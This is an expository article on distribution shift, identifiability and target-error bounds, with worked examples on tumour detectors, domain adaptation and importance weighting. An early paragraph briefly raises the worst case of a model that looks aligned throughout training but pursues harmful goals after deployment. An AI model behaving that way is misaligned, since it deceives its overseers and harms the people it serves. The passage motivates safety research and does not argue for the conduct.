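# Identifiability and generalisation guarantees under distribution shift for high-dimensional and multimodal models

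## What a guarantee under distribution shift must establish

Distribution shift is the difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on, the source, and the data it is later used on, the target. For example, a tumour detector trained on slides from three hospitals may be used in a fourth, whose laboratory stains the same kind of tissue differently. Two bodies of theory deal with what can be proved about such a model. Learning theory gives upper bounds on its error on the target. Identifiability theory deals with whether the data determine a unique function, or a unique set of hidden causes, behind the observations.

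Both theories now have to deal with high-dimensional data, in which each input is a long list of numbers and each number counts as a dimension. Even a small colour image, 96 by 96 pixels, has 27,648 dimensions, and no training set comes close to filling a space of that size. Multimodal data combine several types of observation, or modalities, in each example, such as a photograph with its caption or a film with its soundtrack. The object in a scene influences both the photograph and the caption, while the lighting may affect only the photograph. A distribution shift can change one modality but not the other, or change the relationship between them.

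AI safety researchers worry about models that behave well in training and unsafely elsewhere. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, traces this problem to the mathematical fact that infinitely many functions match any training set but differ on other inputs, so the data alone do not determine how a model will act. In the worst case the agenda describes, a model is indistinguishable from an aligned one throughout training but pursues harmful goals after deployment.

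### The ordinary guarantee, and the step that fails

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the standard guarantee for the case without shift. Draw $N$ labelled examples independently from one distribution. For a classifier $h$, let $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)$ be its share of mistakes on those examples and $\mathrm{err}(h)$ its probability of a mistake on a fresh example from the same distribution. The hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of predictors from which the learning method chooses, here a finite one. The two errors lie within $\epsilon$ of each other, for all members of the class at once, with a probability of $1-\delta$ or more, provided that

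$$N \ge \frac{\ln\left(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta\right)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$ For a million candidate predictors, a tolerance of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.01, about 3,820 examples are enough.

The proof first considers a single fixed $h$. Its errors on the sample are independent 0/1 variables with mean $\mathrm{err}(h)$, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that their average differs from the mean by more than $\epsilon$ at $2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$. Because the learner picks $h$ after seeing the sample, the proof then sums this bound over all $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidates.

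Both steps remain valid under distribution shift, but they don't address the target error. The coin flips come from the source, so their mean is the source error, and more source data only make the estimate of that error more precise. A guarantee under shift must connect the target error to something that can be estimated from the available data, which requires an assumption about how source and target are related.

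Even without shift, the guarantee can be true but too weak to be useful. For networks of threshold units with $p$ parameters, Zhao derives a bound that constrains the error only when the number of examples is at least of the order of $p$. Many working networks have far more parameters than examples and can fit random labels. For them, such a bound is vacuous, meaning that the upper limit it gives on the error is no better than guessing. A held-out test set from the source avoids this problem because the predictor is fixed before it is tested on those examples, but the test set does not address the shift.

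### Three kinds of shift

The *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning uses cats and dogs to show why some assumption is unavoidable. Suppose the distribution of pictures stays the same, but every animal formerly labelled a cat is now labelled a dog and vice versa. Someone who sees only the new pictures cannot tell whether the labels have changed, yet a classifier that was perfect is now always wrong.

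The usual restrictions come from factorising the joint distribution of input $x$ and label $y$ in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and letting one factor in a product change while the other stays fixed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes the three resulting cases.

- Covariate shift: the inputs change in frequency, so $p(x)$ differs, but the rule $p(y \mid x)$ that links input to label stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning has a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then meets only cartoons.
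- Label shift, or prior probability shift: $p(y)$ changes and $p(x \mid y)$ does not. In the example of *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025), prevention makes an infection rarer, while the people who do have it show the same clinical behaviour as before. The assumption is natural when the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms.
- A change in the labelling rule, or concept shift: $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes while $p(x)$ stays fixed. The same soft drink has different names in different parts of the United States.

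These are assumptions about how the data arise, and unlabelled target inputs cannot confirm them. In the example of the swapped cats and dogs, the labelling rule changes but the inputs do not. Covariate shift and label shift can also both hold at once when the input fully determines the label.

### Inside and outside the training support

Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used university students as its healthy controls. The data therefore included no healthy older men, on whom the test would have to work, and a classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones and alcohol consumption. The book describes this as extreme covariate shift that conventional methods probably could not have corrected.

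The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, give the formal version: a point $x$ belongs to the support if every open set around it, however small, has positive probability. For a target whose support lies inside that of the source, covariate shift has a clean remedy. Weight each source example by the density ratio $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, the target density of the input divided by its source density. Then

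$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_S}\big[\,w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\big],$$

and source data estimate the target error after all. At an input that the target produces and the source never does, the ratio is infinite and the identity breaks down.

A conditional probability such as $p_S(y \mid x)$ is unique only up to sets to which the source gives probability zero. Outside the source support it can take any value without contradicting the source distribution, and Chen and Xia show that its average over a target reaching beyond that support is therefore arbitrary. No source sample could contradict the assumption that the labelling rule stays the same there. Classical bounds, which limit target error by source error plus a measure of the shift, can contain a term that is undefined in this way. Chen and Xia propose a replacement that compares target inputs mainly with nearby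 source inputs. To make up for the missing data, it requires the predictor and the loss to be Lipschitz, meaning that neither changes faster than a fixed rate.

Support depends only on whether an input can occur, not on how often, so an input with a source probability of one in a billion lies inside the support even though hardly any training set contains it. Theorems therefore often assume overlap, meaning that the source distribution assigns enough probability to the inputs that occur in the target.

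### Identifiability

Beyond the support, any prediction rests on assumptions about how the data came about. Identifiability is the property that those assumptions and the observed distribution together leave only one answer. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a class of models, let $P_m$ be the distribution of observations under model $m$, and let $\sim$ be an equivalence relation that groups models whose differences are harmless. The class is identifiable up to $\sim$ if, for all $m, m'$ in $\mathcal{M}$,

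$$P_m = P_{m'} \;\Longrightarrow\; m \sim m'.$$

Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the most common application with a renderer. An unknown mixing function generates each photograph from a few latent factors, which are unobserved variables such as the object's type, position and colour, and the lighting. The question is whether these factors can be recovered from the images alone. The answer needs an equivalence class because different descriptions of the factors can produce identical images. For example, colour can be described by red, green and blue values or by hue, saturation and brightness. Hidden categories are similarly ambiguous, since swapping the names of a hidden attribute's states leaves the observed distribution unchanged, as *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) notes. That paper therefore uses the weaker notion of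 generic identifiability, under which the observed distribution determines the parameters, up to such a renaming, for almost all parameter values.

An identifiability theorem's value depends on the size of its equivalence class. Component-wise identifiability recovers each factor separately, up to order and an invertible rescaling. Block identifiability recovers a group of factors together but may mix the factors within it. Linear identifiability determines the whole representation up to an invertible linear map. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that without any such result, an invertible remixing of the coordinates fits the data equally well, so a claim that one coordinate stands for speech and another for music has no stable meaning.

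### Two curves and one training window

The definition applies just as well when the model is an ordinary function and the question is how it continues past the data. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, use it in this sense and make no claim about latent factors. Their opening example sets $\sin x$ beside its Taylor polynomial of degree 9,

$$x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}.$$

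The sine function and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial around 0 differ by at most 0.007 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. At $x = 3\pi$, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Their main proposition quantifies how little the window can reveal. Let two curves differ on the window by $\epsilon_W$ in root mean square, and let $n$ observations carry Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Take any procedure that reads the data and names one of the curves, cross-validation included. Under the less favourable of the two truths, it is right with probability at most

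$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon_W}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For a gap of 0.007, noise of 0.2 and 100 observations, this comes to 57%, little better than a coin toss. With 10,000 observations it is 96% and hardly a limit any more, so for a given pair of distinct curves the result bites only when data are scarce or noisy. But there are always closer pairs. A smooth curve can equal the sine exactly on the window and bend away after it; then $\epsilon_W = 0$, and no sample size helps.

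The first experiment has no noise, so the proposition places no limit on it, as the paper acknowledges. The experiment tests what learners do in practice. A network with five hidden layers of 256 units learned the sine on the window from the raw value of $x$. Its relative error was 0.3% inside the window and 155.9% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$, where always predicting zero would have given an error of 100%. An identical network that received the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ instead of $x$ had an error of 0.3% in both places. The training window covers the whole circle on which this pair lies, so inputs from outside the window map to points already covered in training. This is a demonstration and not an even comparison, since the second network receives the answer as one of its inputs. If the true function had been the polynomial, the second network's error outside the window would have been 99.8%.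 The choice of features determined how the networks extrapolated, and their fit on the window could not show which choice was right.

Standard model selection helps only partly. Over 300 trials, cross-validation inside the window selected the periodic features 244 times and a polynomial the other 56. Validation on points just outside the window selected the periodic features every time, but it requires data from there. Pretrained models also have their own biases. TimesFM, a forecasting model, received values of the polynomial and produced a continuation 9.5% away from the sine wave and 99.8% away from the polynomial.

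In a controlled study in the same paper, Aguilar and colleagues tested whether the right features are enough, using functions periodic in $d$ variables for which they knew the correct features exactly. They found that the model class must also be able to express how the variables interact, and that the number of examples must be of the order of $4^d$, which is 256 for four variables and 65,536 for eight. Low error in the window does not show that the features are right. With the frequency off by 10%, the error in the window was 0.004, lower than the 0.008 of the exact features, but outside the window it rose from 0.008 to 0.258. With four interacting variables, correct features for only some of them gave worse results outside the window than no features at all.

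The evidence on images comes from the hospital slides. A network was trained to detect tumours in patches of 96 by 96 pixels from three hospitals. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random tumour patch above a random normal one, was 0.998 at those hospitals but 0.754 at a hospital it had not seen. Re-rendering every image in one common stain, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, raised the AUC at the unseen hospital to 0.984. Simply standardising each image's colour channels did as well, at 0.987, so the result supports correcting for colour more than it supports the physical model.

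### From identification to prediction

When the data single out one model, its structure can justify predictions that the data alone could not. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) shows that two auxiliary environments (further training distributions that share the causal mechanisms) identify a causal model well enough to justify predictions on data generated by interventions. This requires every noise term in the system to shift in at least two environments.

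Identification does not by itself yield low error. In *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026), three conditions make the model identifiable, and a fourth extends the result to deployment by requiring the features there to stay within the training support with a bounded density ratio. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, give an exact criterion for a broad family of latent-variable models observed under several conditions. If two such models agree on all the observed conditions, some transformation of the latent space maps one to the other and preserves the log-density ratios between those conditions. The models also agree on an unseen condition exactly when the transformation preserves the ratio there too, which agreement on the observed conditions does not ensure. Reizinger and colleagues note that most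 identifiability theorems assume infinite data and fully converged training, so they do not bound the error of a network trained on a finite sample.

Low error does not require full identification. If target inputs stay between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the Taylor polynomial differs from the sine by at most 0.007. Similarly, if a method recovers latent factors only up to a rotation, a linear classifier on top can undo the rotation and make the same predictions as it would from the true factors. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) corrects a biased measurement using latent variables known only up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant), and describes recovery of the true causal variables as "sufficient but not necessary" for its purpose.

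## Error bounds on an unlabelled target and their impossibility theorems

Learning theory aims directly for low error on the target, without first identifying a model. In the most studied setting, the learner has labelled examples from the source but only unlabelled inputs from the target. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from a user's office mail and is then used on the same user's private mailbox, where the messages are available but nobody has marked which are spam.

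### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the best-known bound for this setting. Besides the source error it contains two quantities. The discrepancy is the largest change, from source to target, in how often two predictors of the class disagree:

$$\mathrm{disc} = \max_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \big|\Pr\nolimits_S[h \neq h'] - \Pr\nolimits_T[h\neq h']\big|.$$

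The joint optimal error is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single predictor in the class achieves:

$$\lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \big[\mathrm{err}_S(h) + \mathrm{err}_T(h)\big].$$

The bound then holds for every $h$ in the class:

$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) \le \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \mathrm{disc} + \lambda.$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality twice. Let $h^*$ be the predictor that achieves $\lambda$. If $h$ is wrong about a target input, then either $h$ disagrees with $h^*$ there or $h^*$ is wrong as well. This gives the first line below. The rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most the discrepancy, which gives the second line. On the source, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which gives the third.

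$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{err}_T(h) &\le \Pr\nolimits_T[h\neq h^*] + \mathrm{err}_T(h^*)\\
&\le \Pr\nolimits_S[h\neq h^*] + \mathrm{disc} + \mathrm{err}_T(h^*)\\
&\le \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \mathrm{err}_S(h^*) + \mathrm{disc} + \mathrm{err}_T(h^*).
\end{aligned}$$

The two errors of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$.

A held-out labelled sample gives the source error. Estimating the discrepancy requires no labels, because it depends only on how often predictors disagree. To estimate it, one trains a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell source inputs from target inputs. The discriminator must work by flagging the inputs on which some fixed pair of predictors from the class disagree. If the class contains the opposite of each of its predictors, the estimated discrepancy is 1 minus the sum of the best discriminator's error rates on the two samples. For example, if the best discriminator misclassifies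 20% of each sample, the estimated discrepancy is 0.6.

The estimate from $m$ unlabelled inputs on each side has a sampling error. Redko and colleagues give the correction as

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2V\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and $V$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its predictors can label in every possible way. For thresholds on a line, with $V=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, a million inputs from each side bring the correction down to about 0.02.

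No amount of such data is enough to estimate $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ depends on the target labels. Redko and colleagues survey later bounds for other losses and other distances between distributions, and most of these also contain a term that the learner cannot estimate.

Suppose a classifier has a source error of 0.05, the discrepancy is 0.6, and we assume that $\lambda$ is 0.02. The bound on the target error is then 0.67, which is vacuous because coin tossing has an error of 0.5. The classifier may still be good, since these figures are compatible with a true target error of 0.03. For the bound to reach 0.1, the discrepancy would have to fall to 0.03. The best discriminator would then misclassify 48.5% of each sample, so source and target would have to be almost indistinguishable.

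The discrepancy is often large for reasons unrelated to the label. In a rich class, two tumour detectors may disagree exactly on the slides with one laboratory's stain. That pair alone can bring the discrepancy close to 1, even when the detector in use ignores colour. A smaller class has a smaller discrepancy but usually a larger $\lambda$. If the class contains only "always yes" and "always no", the discrepancy is zero for every source and target, and $\lambda$ is 1 when both have balanced labels.

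### Why covariate shift does not replace either term

The bound holds for every predictor in the class, including one chosen without looking at the target, so it does not show what a learner could achieve by using the target inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that neither using those inputs nor assuming covariate shift, where the rule linking input to label stays fixed, removes the need for small discrepancy and small $\lambda$.

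They prove two theorems of the same form. For every $\epsilon>0$, there are a labelled source distribution and a distribution of target inputs such that, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling rule satisfies covariate shift but gives the learner a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. One theorem holds with $\lambda$ at most $\epsilon$ and covers classes that contain something like a family of thresholds, including linear classifiers. The other holds with the discrepancy at most $\epsilon$ and covers every class of finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs.

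In the construction for small discrepancy, the source is uniform on the points 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, all with label 0, and the target is uniform on 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The class consists of thresholds, which predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 from there on. Any two thresholds disagree on an interval, and the numbers of odd and even points in an interval differ by at most one. The discrepancy is therefore 1/6, and adding more points makes it arbitrarily small.

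In one possible world, all the even points have label 0, and in another they all have label 1. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no input occurs in both source and target, so a single labelling rule fits both distributions. The learner receives the same data in either world. Its prediction for each even point is therefore right in one world and wrong in the other, so its target errors in the two worlds add up to 1. For each possible training sample, the error is then at least 1/2 in at least one world. It follows that in at least one world the error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2 over training samples, and there the learner fails as the theorem states.

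The two worlds differ in $\lambda$. If the even points have label 0, the threshold that always predicts 0 makes no errors on the source or the target, so $\lambda=0$. If they have label 1, every threshold has a joint error of at least 5/6.

The example for the theorem on small $\lambda$ has a source spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The source label is 1 everywhere except between 0.97 and 0.99, where it is 0. The whole target lies between 0.99 and 1, on points that alternate with those of the source. If the target labels are all 1, the constant prediction 1 has a source error of 0.02 and no target error. If they are all 0, a cut-off at 0.97 has a source error of 0.01 and no target error. So $\lambda$ is at most 0.02 in both cases, as in the worked example above, and the discrepancy is 0.99.

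Each of the obvious strategies does badly under one of the two possible labellings of the target. Minimising the source error leads to the cut-off at 0.97, which is wrong on the whole target if its labels are 1. Reweighting the source sample to resemble the target puts the weight on source points above 0.99, whose label is 1. The resulting classifier predicts 1 on the target, which is wrong on the whole target if its labels are 0.

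These results do not contradict the density-ratio correction for covariate shift, which requires the source to cover the target, because the two supports in these constructions are disjoint. Ben-David and colleagues point out that one could give every missing point a tiny source probability without changing much. This holds for any fixed sample size, since the sample will almost certainly miss those points, but a large enough sample would eventually contain them. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* shows that the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related and with a small class that contains a perfect predictor for the target. Most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, however, and in some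 settings the number of labelled source examples needed then returns to the ordinary dependence on VC dimension. Unlabelled target data therefore provably help when the assumptions are strong enough.

The weak point of the constructions is their strange labelling rules. It is hard to imagine labels for tumours or spam that alternate between neighbouring points. If the rule satisfies a Lipschitz condition like the one Chen and Xia impose on predictor and loss, nearby source points carry information about the target, and the odd and even points cannot have opposite labels once they lie close together. The theorems show that adaptation needs an assumption of this kind, but not that it is hopeless in ordinary problems.

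*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a later bound that replaces $\lambda$ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules, which is zero under covariate shift. The proof applies the discrepancy to the pair formed by $h$ and a true labelling rule, so it needs that rule to belong to the class. Without this assumption, covariate shift and small discrepancy are not sufficient. In the example of the odd and even points, when the even points have label 1, the constant prediction 0 has no source error, the discrepancy is 1/6 and the labelling rule is the same in both domains, yet the target error is 1.

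### Making source and target look alike

The bound has inspired a family of training methods for cases where the discrepancy is too large on raw inputs. They learn a representation $z=g(x)$ in which source and target have similar distributions, and train a classifier on $z$. In a domain-adversarial neural network, a discriminator is trained to predict from $z$ whether an input came from source or target, while $g$ is trained to make the discriminator less accurate and to keep the source error low. This reduces both estimable terms of the bound, but $\lambda$ is now defined over predictors that take only $z$ as input, and it can increase.

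Zhao and colleagues give a one-dimensional example. Source inputs are uniform between $-1$ and 0, with label 1 above $-1/2$. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below $3/2$. The classifier that predicts 1 between $-1/2$ and $3/2$ is perfect on both, so $\lambda=0$. A representation that shifts the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 makes both uniform between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can separate them. However, the upper half of this interval has label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target, and the lower half has the reverse. Any classifier on the representation is therefore correct at each point in exactly one domain, so its source and target errors add up to 1, and a source error of 0.05 implies a target error of 0.95.

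That example depends on an unlucky alignment. When the labels have different frequencies in source and target, no alignment can avoid the damage. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with midpoint $M=(P+Q)/2$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of $P$ and $Q$ from $M$. It lies between 0 and 1 when measured in bits, and its square root $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is a distance. Zhao and colleagues prove that

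$$\mathrm{err}_S + \mathrm{err}_T \ge \tfrac12\Big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

whenever the distance between the label distributions, $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_S,Y_T)$, is at least as large as the distance between the representations, $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_S,Z_T)$. The predictions are a function of the representation, so their distributions in source and target can be no further apart than the representations are. On each side, the distance between predicted and true label frequencies is at most the square root of the error. The triangle inequality then gives $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_S,Y_T) \le d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_S,Z_T) + \sqrt{\mathrm{err}_S}+\sqrt{\mathrm{err}_T}$, and squaring yields the result.

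If half of a tumour detector's source patches show a tumour but only one in ten of its target patches does, the divergence between the label distributions is about 0.147 bits. With perfectly aligned representations, the information-theoretic bound then requires the source and target errors to add up to at least 0.073. For two classes, counting gives a much stronger limit. Perfect alignment forces the detector to report tumours equally often in both domains, so if it makes no mistakes on the source, it reports them in 50% of the target patches. Only 10% of those patches have one, so it is wrong about at least 40% of the target. The information-theoretic bound is thus correct but loose. In the example on the line, where label frequencies are equal, it gives zero although the true sum is 1, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

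Their experiments with domain-adversarial networks on three collections of digit images fit the theory. Target accuracy rose quickly, peaked within about ten iterations and then declined while source accuracy kept improving. The label frequencies differed between the collections, but the experiments cannot show whether this difference or a bad alignment, like the one on the line, caused the decline.

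Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extend the lower bound to any number of classes and propose a different condition, generalised label shift. Under this condition, the representation has the same distribution within each class in source and target, $p_S(z\mid y)=p_T(z\mid y)$, but the class frequencies may differ. The joint error of any classifier on such a representation is at most twice its worst per-class error on the source.

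The condition also lets us estimate the target's class frequencies without labels. Suppose the detector misclassifies 10% of the source patches in each class and reports tumours in 18% of the target patches. If the true tumour rate in the target is $p$, then $0.9p+0.1(1-p)=0.18$, which gives $p=0.1$. Training can then align the target with a source sample reweighted to that rate. Tachet des Combes and colleagues report large improvements where label frequencies differ strongly. But generalised label shift is again an assumption about target labels. In the example on the line, the estimated frequencies match and the alignment is perfect even though the classes are swapped.

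### Estimating accuracy without target labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, show that estimating a model's accuracy on an unlabelled target is in general no easier than improving the model. Suppose we know the source distribution $p_S(x,y)$ and the target input distribution $p_T(x)$ exactly, so that sample size is not a limitation. The target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is then identifiable if and only if these distributions, together with the assumptions about the shift, uniquely determine the target labelling rule $p_T(y\mid x)$.

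If the rule that gives the probability of each label for an input is known, a classifier's accuracy follows from it. To show the converse with two classes, suppose two different rules fit everything that is known. A classifier that predicts 1 wherever the first rule makes label 1 more likely than the second does, and 0 elsewhere, is more accurate under the first rule than under the second. Its accuracy therefore can't be determined, because the data don't determine which rule is true.

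Covariate shift identifies the rule when the source covers the target, and so does label shift, but the two assumptions can identify different rules from the same data. In the example of Garg and colleagues, the inputs in each class follow their own normal distribution. We can set the centres at $-1$ and 1, with unit variance, and have equal numbers of both classes in the source. The target inputs are then a mixture, with 90% from the left-hand distribution and 10% from the right-hand one. Under label shift, 90% of the target belongs to the left-hand class. Under covariate shift, each input keeps the label probabilities it had in the source, so the two distributions in the target mixture no longer correspond to the two classes.

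A classifier that predicts the right-hand class above a cut-off of 1 is wrong on 26% of the source. On the target, its error is 7% under label shift and about 22% under covariate shift. Every estimator receives the same source distribution and target inputs in both cases, so it must return the same estimate for both. Garg and colleagues state that the two errors differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong, because in this symmetric case a cut-off at 0 has an error of 16% under both.

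The same paper nevertheless proposes Average Thresholded Confidence, a method that often works. It chooses a confidence threshold such that the share of source examples below it equals the source error, then predicts that the target error will equal the share of target inputs below the same threshold. On several image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. This is evidence that those shifts mostly preserve the relation between confidence and correctness. The theorem implies that the method must fail on some other shifts.

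A modest number of labelled target examples removes the difficulty. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,060 randomly chosen target inputs with labels are enough to estimate the error of one fixed classifier to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, whatever the shift. A moderate number of labels can also make the source data unnecessary for training. In an analysis that Redko and colleagues reproduce, the best weight on the source falls to zero once the number of labelled target examples reaches roughly $V/(\mathrm{disc}+\lambda)^2$, where $V$ is the VC dimension. This is about 260 for $V = 100$ and the values of $\mathrm{disc}$ and $\lambda$ in the worked example.

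### Shift multiaccuracy

For users without any target labels, Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, sharpens the old bound. The work is a recent single-author preprint, though the inequalities below are short enough to check by hand. Its benchmark, the shift multiaccuracy error of a possibly randomised predictor $h$, compares $h$ with every member $f$ of the class:

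$$\mathrm{SMAE}(h)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{H}}\big(\Pr\nolimits_T[h\neq f]-\mathrm{err}_S(f)\big).$$

A small value means that $h$ disagrees with each $f$ on the target at a rate at most slightly above $f$'s error rate on the source. A candidate $f$ that is accurate on the source must therefore agree with $h$ on most of the target, whereas an inaccurate one constrains $h$ little. The definition uses source labels and target inputs but no target labels, so a learner can estimate the value and minimise it directly.

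If source and target inputs have the same distribution, the quantity reduces to the multiaccuracy error $\mathrm{MAE}(h)$, which uses source data alone. The preprint's two inequalities are

$$\mathrm{SMAE}(h)\le \mathrm{MAE}(h)+\mathrm{disc}_h, \qquad \mathrm{err}_T(h)\le \mathrm{SMAE}(h)+\lambda.$$

Here $\mathrm{disc}_h$ is the largest increase, from source to target, in the disagreement between $h$ and a member of the class. It excludes pairs of predictors that do not include $h$. The left inequality follows from adding and subtracting $\Pr_S[h\neq f]$. The right inequality uses the $f$ that achieves $\lambda$. The target error of $h$ is at most its disagreement with $f$ on the target plus the target error of $f$, and that disagreement is at most $\mathrm{SMAE}(h)$ plus the source error of $f$.

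Standard algorithms can find a predictor whose multiaccuracy error is at most a small $\epsilon$, so its target error is at most $\lambda+\mathrm{disc}_h+\epsilon$. The older approach, which minimises the source error, guarantees $\mathrm{opt}+\lambda+\mathrm{disc}_h$ up to sampling error, where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the smallest source error in the class. The new bound removes $\mathrm{opt}$. The older bound included unavoidable source errors twice, because $\lambda$ already includes the source error of its best predictor.

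A method with a better guarantee can choose a worse predictor. Suppose there is no shift, 70% of the labels are 1 regardless of the input, and the class contains only the two constant predictions. Always predicting 1 has an error and a multiaccuracy error of 0.3. Predicting 1 at random 70% of the time reduces the multiaccuracy error to zero but raises the actual error to 0.42. The new bound of 0.6 for the random predictor is tighter than the old bound of 0.9, but the old method chooses the predictor with the lower error.

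Multiaccuracy lowers the bound only slightly when the discrepancy term dominates. If a multiaccurate predictor existed with the same discrepancy as in the worked example, the bound would fall from 0.67 to 0.62, which is still vacuous. Stavropoulos also notes that computing discrepancies can be intractable even for simple classes. He developed the benchmark largely for learners that may refuse to predict.

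The term $\lambda$ remains because the benchmark does not depend on the target labels. On the odd and even points, the constant prediction 0 has a shift multiaccuracy error of 1/6 in both worlds. In the world where the even points have label 0, $\lambda$ is zero and the bound is 1/6, while the true error is zero. In the other world, $\lambda$ is 5/6, and the bound and the true error are both 1.

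## Why overlap and sample size fail in high dimension

If the source covers the target and the labelling rule stays fixed, reweighting by the density ratio gives a correct estimate of target error without target labels. In high dimension, reweighting can need more data than anyone could collect, and the overlap it relies on becomes a very strong assumption.

### Reweighting the source sample

Suppose 90% of the source patches come from scanner A and 10% from scanner B, while the target patches are split evenly between the two. A fixed tumour detector misclassifies 2% of the patches from A and 20% of those from B, so its source error is 3.8% and its target error is 11%. The density ratio is 5/9 for scanner A and 5 for scanner B. Weighting each source mistake by this ratio gives $0.9\cdot\tfrac59\cdot 0.02+0.1\cdot 5\cdot 0.2=0.11$, which is the target error.

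The general method, importance weighting, averages the mistakes on $n$ source examples, each weighted by its density ratio $w(x_i)$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_T(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1\{h(x_i)\neq y_i\}.$$

Each term has the expectation

$$\int p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\Pr[h(x)\neq y\mid x]\,dx=\int p_T(x)\,\Pr[h(x)\neq y\mid x]\,dx=\mathrm{err}_T(h).$$

The source density cancels, and under covariate shift the conditional probability is the same on both sides. The estimate is therefore unbiased for every $n$. That is a statement about the average over many hypothetical samples, however, and a single sample can be far off. The variance of the estimate is

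$$\frac1n\Big(\mathbb E_S\big[w^2\,\mathbf 1\{h\neq y\}\big]-\mathrm{err}_T(h)^2\Big)\le\frac{\mathbb E_S[w^2]}{n}.$$

The second moment $\mathbb E_S[w^2]$ equals 1 when there is no shift and is larger otherwise. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally informative target examples. In the scanner example the second moment is 2.78, so 1,000 source examples are about as informative as 360 target examples. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) uses the second moment to derive a sufficient and a necessary sample size for weighted averages of bounded functions.

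### A small shift in every coordinate

Let the source inputs follow a standard normal distribution in $d$ independent coordinates, and let the target differ only by a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in each. A single coordinate hardly separates the two: the best discriminator that uses only one is right 56% of the time. The density ratio is a product of factors $\exp(0.3x_j-0.045)$, one for each coordinate, and the second moment of each factor is

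$$\mathbb E_S\big[\exp(0.6x_j-0.09)\big]=\exp(0.18-0.09)=\exp(0.09).$$

Since the coordinates are independent, these second moments multiply, which gives $\mathbb E_S[w^2]=\exp(0.09d)$.

| Dimensions $d$ | Second moment of the ratio | Effective size of a million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 407,000 |
| 100 | 8,100 | 123 |
| 1,000 | $1.2\times10^{39}$ | far below 1 |
| 27,648 (a 96 by 96 colour image) | more than $10^{1080}$ | far below 1 |

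An effective size below 1 means that the estimate is useless, and it is usually too low. At $d=1{,}000$ a typical source example has a weight of about $3\times10^{-20}$. The weights average 1 only because of extremely rare examples with enormous weights, and a million draws will almost certainly miss nearly all of those examples' contribution to the average. A predictor that is wrong on every input would then usually get an estimated target error below 0.0001. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes the same systematic underestimation when importance sampling estimates the probability of rare events. Dividing by the sum of the weights stops the estimate from shrinking towards zero, but it still depends on a handful of examples.

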